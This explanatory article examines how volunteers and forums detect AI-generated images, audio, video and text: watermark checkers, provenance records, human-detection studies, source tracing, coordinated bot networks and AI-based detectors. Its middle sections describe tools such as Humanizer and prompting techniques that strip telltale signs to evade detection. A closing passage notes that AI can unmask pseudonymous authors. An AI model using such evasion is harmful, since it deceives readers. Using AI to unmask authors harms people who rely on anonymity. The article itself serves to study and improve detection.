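Until recently, outsiders could rarely check for an invisible watermark. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI reserved its detector for Sora clips for internal use. Anyone can now ask Gemini whether an image or video carries Google's SynthID watermark. OpenAI, Meta and TikTok also have public checkers, though OpenAI's didn't yet accept videos when the EBU reviewed it.

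Volunteers can now run a disputed picture through a watermark or provenance checker before they debate visual clues such as shadows. A match is easy to share, and other members can repeat the check instead of trusting the person who ran it, much as they can open a link to an original photograph.

A negative result is far less useful. Suppose a forum is disputing 1,000 pictures, of which 400 are AI-generated. Half of those 400 come from companies with a checker, and the checkers recognise 80% of that half. They would identify 160 pictures, leaving 240 AI-generated and 600 real ones with no match. An unmatched picture would still have a 29% chance of being AI-generated, down from 40% before the check. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, if the company's checker finds no signal, it gives no definite answer about whether OpenAI's tools made the image, which is sensible.

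Many AI companies have no public tool for detecting media made by their own generators, or have an unreliable one. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies in August 2026 for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one company's tool recognised every image from its own generator.

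Volunteers also have to try each company's checker in turn. According to IPTC (2026), companies that signed the European code have promised to fix this by 2 February 2027, either with a shared system that sends a file to the right checker or with a marker in the file that points to it.

Documented cases of a watermark check settling a real dispute in an online community are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from staged tests. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, Gemini recognised all five images made with Google's generator even though their visible watermarks were gone. That is encouraging, but a tool that worked only 55% of the time would still recognise all five images in about one in 20 such tests.

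Users can mistake a chatbot's opinion about whether a video is AI-generated for a watermark check. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of fake videos made with Sora, although OpenAI makes both products.

### Should communities rely on these marks?

The best argument for watermarks and provenance records is that checking them doesn't require anyone to spot odd hands or waxy skin. Forums such as r/RealOrAI wrongly label many real photographs as AI-generated, and checking for a deliberately embedded watermark should produce far fewer such mistakes. Provenance records can also protect an accused artist. If the artist's software had signed each step of the work, people could inspect that history instead of demanding that the artist draw live, though the artist would need to have turned the feature on before the accusation.

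But marks depend on cooperation, and anyone can download an open model and run it without the marking step. The operators of Matryoshka seem to have used Flux, some versions of which are open. Flux's developer, Black Forest Labs, has signed the European code, but that doesn't stop other people from leaving out the marks when they run downloaded copies.

From January 2027, California will bar sites that host such models from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required marks, according to Mayer Brown (2025). This may reduce the supply of unmarked generators, but it won't affect copies that people already have.

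Detailed records make privacy harder to protect. California requires marks to give the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The identifier might help a company connect a picture to an account, which could endanger someone who makes satire about a repressive government. WITNESS (2026) objected that a draft of the European code raised privacy concerns about watermarks and logging but not about signed records, which most companies would use. The final code encourages companies to leave sensitive information out of these records unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. California bars checkers from showing personal information they find in a file unless that person agrees.

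Wider use of marks could also make people suspicious of anything unmarked. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, told the Washington Post that people might come to distrust all video and photography until someone had authenticated it. That would be unfair to people whose cameras are too old to add provenance records, and to witnesses who remove those records to protect themselves.

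## Does community detection survive as generated media improve?

Many generators still add no watermark, so volunteers will keep relying on faults in the media, searches for originals, checks on a person's past and signs that accounts act together. Better generators remove the faults and make a false past easier to build, but they don't hide an original video or the fact that a dozen accounts posted at once.

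### Faults that people can see or hear

Researchers rarely repeat a detection test on newer generators, but Müller and Choong (2026) did in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. They reran a public listening game five years after its first version. Players hear a clip, say whether it is real and then learn the answer.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Voice systems tested | 13 | 138 |
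| Fake clips recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The overall detection rate for fakes stayed steady despite a decline for some newer systems, because the 138 systems include old ones such as Tacotron 2. Players caught about 75% of the fakes from that older family, but only 61% of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. Newer systems aren't always harder to detect, though. Players caught 77% of the fakes from a recent family that includes F5-TTS.

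A player's verdict of "fake" also became weaker evidence. It multiplied the odds that a clip was fake by about 2.7 in 2021 and 2.0 in 2026, mostly because players more often called real clips fake. Some of the real clips came from collections that didn't exist in 2021 and may have been harder to judge. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells voice generation and detection.

Voice cloning has improved even among recent systems. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (October 2026), listeners heard a real recording and a clone and had to pick the real one. They chose the clone in 27–36% of rounds when it came from Qwen3-TTS, and in at most 9% when it came from Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 or F5-TTS. A perfect clone would be chosen in 50% of rounds. Listeners could identify the clones because the clones lacked the background sounds and the changes of pace and emotion in real speech. They also had a real recording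 for comparison, which someone who answers a scam call does not.

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge whether 36 video clips were AI-generated. Half were, made with Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE. People were right 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of the generated clips that animated a still picture, but only 43% of those made from a written description. A year earlier, in *FakeParts*, people were right 75% of the time about clips from Veo 2 and other generators, but they saw different clips, so the difference doesn't show that detection got worse.

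Newer generators have not always produced faces that are harder to detect. A review, *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, describes an experiment in which people found faces from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 harder to spot than those from earlier generators. But in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people judged faces from diffusion models, the newer technology, to be real less often than they did real faces. Earlier studies had found the reverse for StyleGAN-type faces.

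Detection can depend as much on the choice of pictures as on the generator. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people recognised about 20% of faces made with ChatGPT as AI-generated, compared with about 85% of portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in the 2026 portrait study.

Some signs that an image is AI-generated have clearly become less useful. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, note that OpenAI's 4o image model can produce coherent lettering and correct shadows and reflections. In April 2025 they showed 104 people images of landscapes, buildings and rooms from five generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Kolors. Participants still pointed to bad geometry and lighting, but they often called newer pictures just "too perfect", an impression that a professional photographer's work can also give.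 They caught FLUX.1-dev's images only 29% of the time, a figure based on five pictures.

The best-known sign of AI-generated writing was the word "delve". *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that its frequency in arXiv abstracts began to fall after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly named it as typical of ChatGPT. Writers may have started deleting it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, instead favours the explanation that newer models stopped producing the word. Only some of the words known as signs of AI became less common, whereas writers hiding their use of AI should have dropped them all. *Beyond Via* (2026) also found that newer models had stopped using "delve" and "intricate".

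The denser word choice and wider vocabulary in the conference papers did not reverse. A reader can't easily notice those features in one paragraph, so they are more useful to software than to forum members.

### Do published lists of signs help deceivers more?

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models what happens once people start watching for a sign of AI writing. Each writer decides how much of a text to leave to AI and how much effort to spend removing the sign, and is penalised if too much of the sign remains. In the model, the sign becomes more common when AI arrives, then less common once the penalty exists. Word frequencies in arXiv abstracts have risen and then fallen in this way more often since language models arrived than in earlier years.

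The penalty can even lead some writers to use AI more. If the sign also makes the prose worse, removing it improves the AI's draft, and a writer who has to do that editing anyway may give the AI more of the work. The model proves that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Honest writers may also spend time removing a supposed sign from their own prose.

Wikipedia's list has had a direct effect of this kind. Humanizer, the add-on that strips such signs from text, launched in January 2026 with 24 patterns from the list, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia's Guide to Spotting AI Is Now Being Used To Hide AI*. A version now comes installed by default with an AI agent called Hermes, as Chen's *Humanizer* page shows.

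Whether the list does more good than harm depends on how many people use such tools. Suppose readers catch 40% of AI texts without a list and 60% with one, but only 20% of texts that have gone through a tool like Humanizer. In that case, the list helps overall if fewer than half of AI texts go through such a tool. Nobody has measured any of these shares, and GitHub stars show interest rather than use.

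Evidence from early 2025 suggests that telling a model to avoid a list of telltale signs doesn't fool the best readers. *Beyond Detection* (2026) recounts that five experienced readers together misjudged only one article in 300, even though some of the texts were written using instructions drawn from experts' own explanations of how they spot AI writing. The model that wrote these disguised texts, o1-pro, is now old.

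A list of telltale signs seems to help ordinary readers only if they practise. Högemann and colleagues cite an experiment with StyleGAN2 faces in which training on typical flaws raised accuracy from 48% to 59%. According to NPR's *Wikipedia editors publish new guide* (2025), Wikipedia's editors have had to look for subtler signs as models advanced, such as "enduring legacy" and similar clichés.

A list of stock phrases is therefore probably still worth publishing, because many people who paste in AI text don't try to hide it. The list will work for longer against them than against people who do try. Advice to check whether a cited source supports a sentence should stay useful much longer, since a deceiver can't get around that check by changing the wording.

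### Invented histories

Looking for evidence that a person exists works less well once anyone can fabricate that evidence. Sienna Rose's childhood photographs, which appeared after listeners asked why the singer had no documented past, are a small example.

CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, works on a larger scale. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that it set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many posing as news outlets or political organisations. They also report that it invented fact-checking organisations that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A volunteer who looked up an invented expert might find articles on several such sites and mistake them for independent confirmation.

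The fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 had accounts or promoters on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. OpenAI had not previously disrupted a Russia-linked operation that "went to such elaborate lengths".

Most known operations have been much sloppier. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy wrote in November 2025 that predictions of sophisticated AI-run campaigns had been largely overstated. They cited poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still carried a generator's watermark. But researchers can describe only the operations that somebody caught, and those are likely to be the sloppy ones.

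Volunteers can adapt by relying less on how many traces a supposed person has and more on traces that person could not have made. A venue's record of a concert or an archived page from before the person became popular is better evidence than ten profiles. These checks take longer than a web search.

### When is there an original to find?

Source tracing doesn't depend on how realistic a fake looks. Antibot4Navalny could expose a cloned professor because the operators had started from a real recording that was still online. A video generated from a written description has no original recording to find, though its first upload may still show who made it. In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, people also found videos of this kind the hardest to recognise by eye, so source tracing and visual inspection are likely to fail on the same items.

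A simple model separates the number of searchers from the chance that there is anything to find. Let q be the probability that a decisive trace exists online, such as an original video or a maker's dated upload. If it exists, each of n people independently finds it with probability p. The thread's chance of finding it is then:

q × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

With p = 0.04 and n = 50, the second factor is about 0.87.

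| Chance that a trace exists (q) | 10 searchers | 50 searchers | 200 searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 78% | 90% |
| 50% | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| 10% | 3% | 9% | 10% |

When q is 10%, going from 50 searchers to 200 increases the thread's chances by about one percentage point. Raising q to 20% would double them. An AI company could help raise q by letting people search for pictures its generator has made.

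The 4% is close to the share of reasoned comments on r/RealOrAI that traced a source, in data ending in April 2026. But that share includes comments on items with no trace to find, so it is nearer to q × p than to p. If half the items had a trace, p would be about 8%. The forum's data also suggest a minimum for q, because commenters can only find traces that exist. Sources appear in about 21% of the thread summaries that Elmas analysed, from February to April 2026. If those sources were decisive, q was at least 21% for those posts. Nobody has tracked how q changes as generators improve.

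Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic:

- Searches aren't independent. If all 50 people use the same reverse image search and it hasn't indexed the original, they may have little more chance than one person.
- People differ in skill. One specialist who knows where to look can be worth more than 50 casual searchers, so the formula may underrate a small expert forum.
- People stop looking once a thread seems to have reached a verdict, which makes n smaller than the number of commenters.
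- The model assumes that others recognise the right trace when someone posts it and never accept a wrong one.

Traces can also disappear. An uploader may delete the first post within a day, so a thread that might have succeeded that day could fail if it starts later in the week.

### Accounts that behave more like people

Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes a network of more than 500 Telegram accounts that posted AI-generated comments. In December 2024, the accounts responded to news of a Peruvian police officer who had dressed as the Grinch to raid a drug den. They posted 28 comments within minutes, many of them indignant about American policy. They also left 45 comments on the Israel–Hamas war and immigration under a skincare advertisement. Some accounts had the same profile photographs or changed their profiles at the same time, and a few posted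 their own prompts. Users complained about bots, and administrators deleted comments and banned accounts.

Other operators seem to be more careful. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* analyses covert pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Over that period, the accounts halved their number of posts and left longer gaps between them. More of the pro-Russia accounts now fall silent for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would. They use a median of six languages, up from two in 2024, and the share of their original posts with images has more than quadrupled. Two Six Technologies thinks AI probably does the translating and makes some of the images, but doesn't name the generators.

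The company sells this kind of analysis and offers the full report on request, so it has an interest in describing the threat as increasingly subtle. But not all of its findings support that description. The number of accounts has not grown much, and a typical account gets one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts, though about 15 pro-Russia accounts a year have tens of thousands of followers.

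The company's software found these accounts with an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%. The study left out deep-cover accounts that never openly support Russia or China, so those figures don't cover them. If operators have moved to such accounts, that could explain some of the drop in posts.

Slower and more varied posting weakens the evidence from timing, but operators who halve each account's posting rate need twice as many accounts to spread the same number of messages. Reused videos, shared targets and simultaneous changes of topic would still connect the accounts, though volunteers would need months of saved posts to see these patterns. X's limits on free data collection make those posts harder to gather.

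### Two forecasts

Pessimists expect visible faults to disappear, volunteers to have more material than they can check, and suspicion to spread to real work. The data best support the last of these predictions. Players of the listening game recognised fewer real voices as real in 2026 than in 2021, and r/RealOrAI became more likely to call real items AI over the year to April 2026.

The evidence is more mixed on whether volunteers can keep up with the volume of AI-written text. Wiki Education found that its staff spent far more time cleaning up AI-written articles than the course participants had probably spent creating them. No group of volunteers can sustain that for long if submissions keep growing. But the number of Wikipedia editors placing AI banners each month also rose in the summer of 2026. A community can also refuse unsupported text without investigating who wrote it.

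Communities do learn to detect generated media, up to a point. In the 2026 listening game, accuracy was 67% over players' first five rounds and 71% for those who had played more than 15, then levelled off after about 20 rounds even though players saw the answer each time. Pavão found little improvement when people repeated a test with difficult Midjourney pictures in 2025. The 2026 portrait study suggests that the public may be adapting to AI faces, but this can't be tested with its data.

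The case for better tools is strongest for text. In May 2026 people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) argues that Granta's approach would have worked a few months later. Given the same prompt and a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) judged authorship correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) 94%. On a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. These models can also quote the passages behind a verdict, which forum members can then discuss. One author works at Pangram, whose detector did equally well.

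Disguised AI text remains harder to detect. *Humanized but Still True?* (November 2026) tested detectors on AI drafts that an open tool had rewritten to sound human. One detector, Jev, flagged 80% of the rewrites but also 24% of the human originals, while two widely used open detectors did barely better than chance. If 5% of texts were disguised AI, only about 15% of Jev's flags would be correct.

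Detectors of AI-generated images and music can quickly become less effective as generators change. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the detector B-Free scored about 99 out of 100 on early versions of Stable Diffusion, 77 on Midjourney v7 and 60 on GPT-Image-1.5. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) found that the scores of detectors trained on Suno v3.5 rose after that version's release in summer 2024 and later fell, as would happen if newer versions had replaced v3.5.

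General AI models have also become better at detecting AI-generated images. In June 2026, the best model in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* only matched people in their twenties and thirties. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol beat that age group, scoring 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait but also labeled 22.7% of the real ones as AI. The portraits dated from July 2025, so the detectors were a year newer than the generators. When a new generator comes out, the detectors available to a forum are usually older than the generator.

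Optimists also point out that real people can prove offline that they exist. A band can play a concert, and a freelance journalist can meet an editor. Such proof doesn't show how someone made a particular song or article, and nobody seems to have measured how often it settles a dispute. It also doesn't help people who need to stay anonymous, and AI is making anonymity harder to keep. Claude Fable 5.2, given only the text, identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Volunteers who investigate state-backed operations under a pseudonym could be exposed the same way if they have published enough under their own names.
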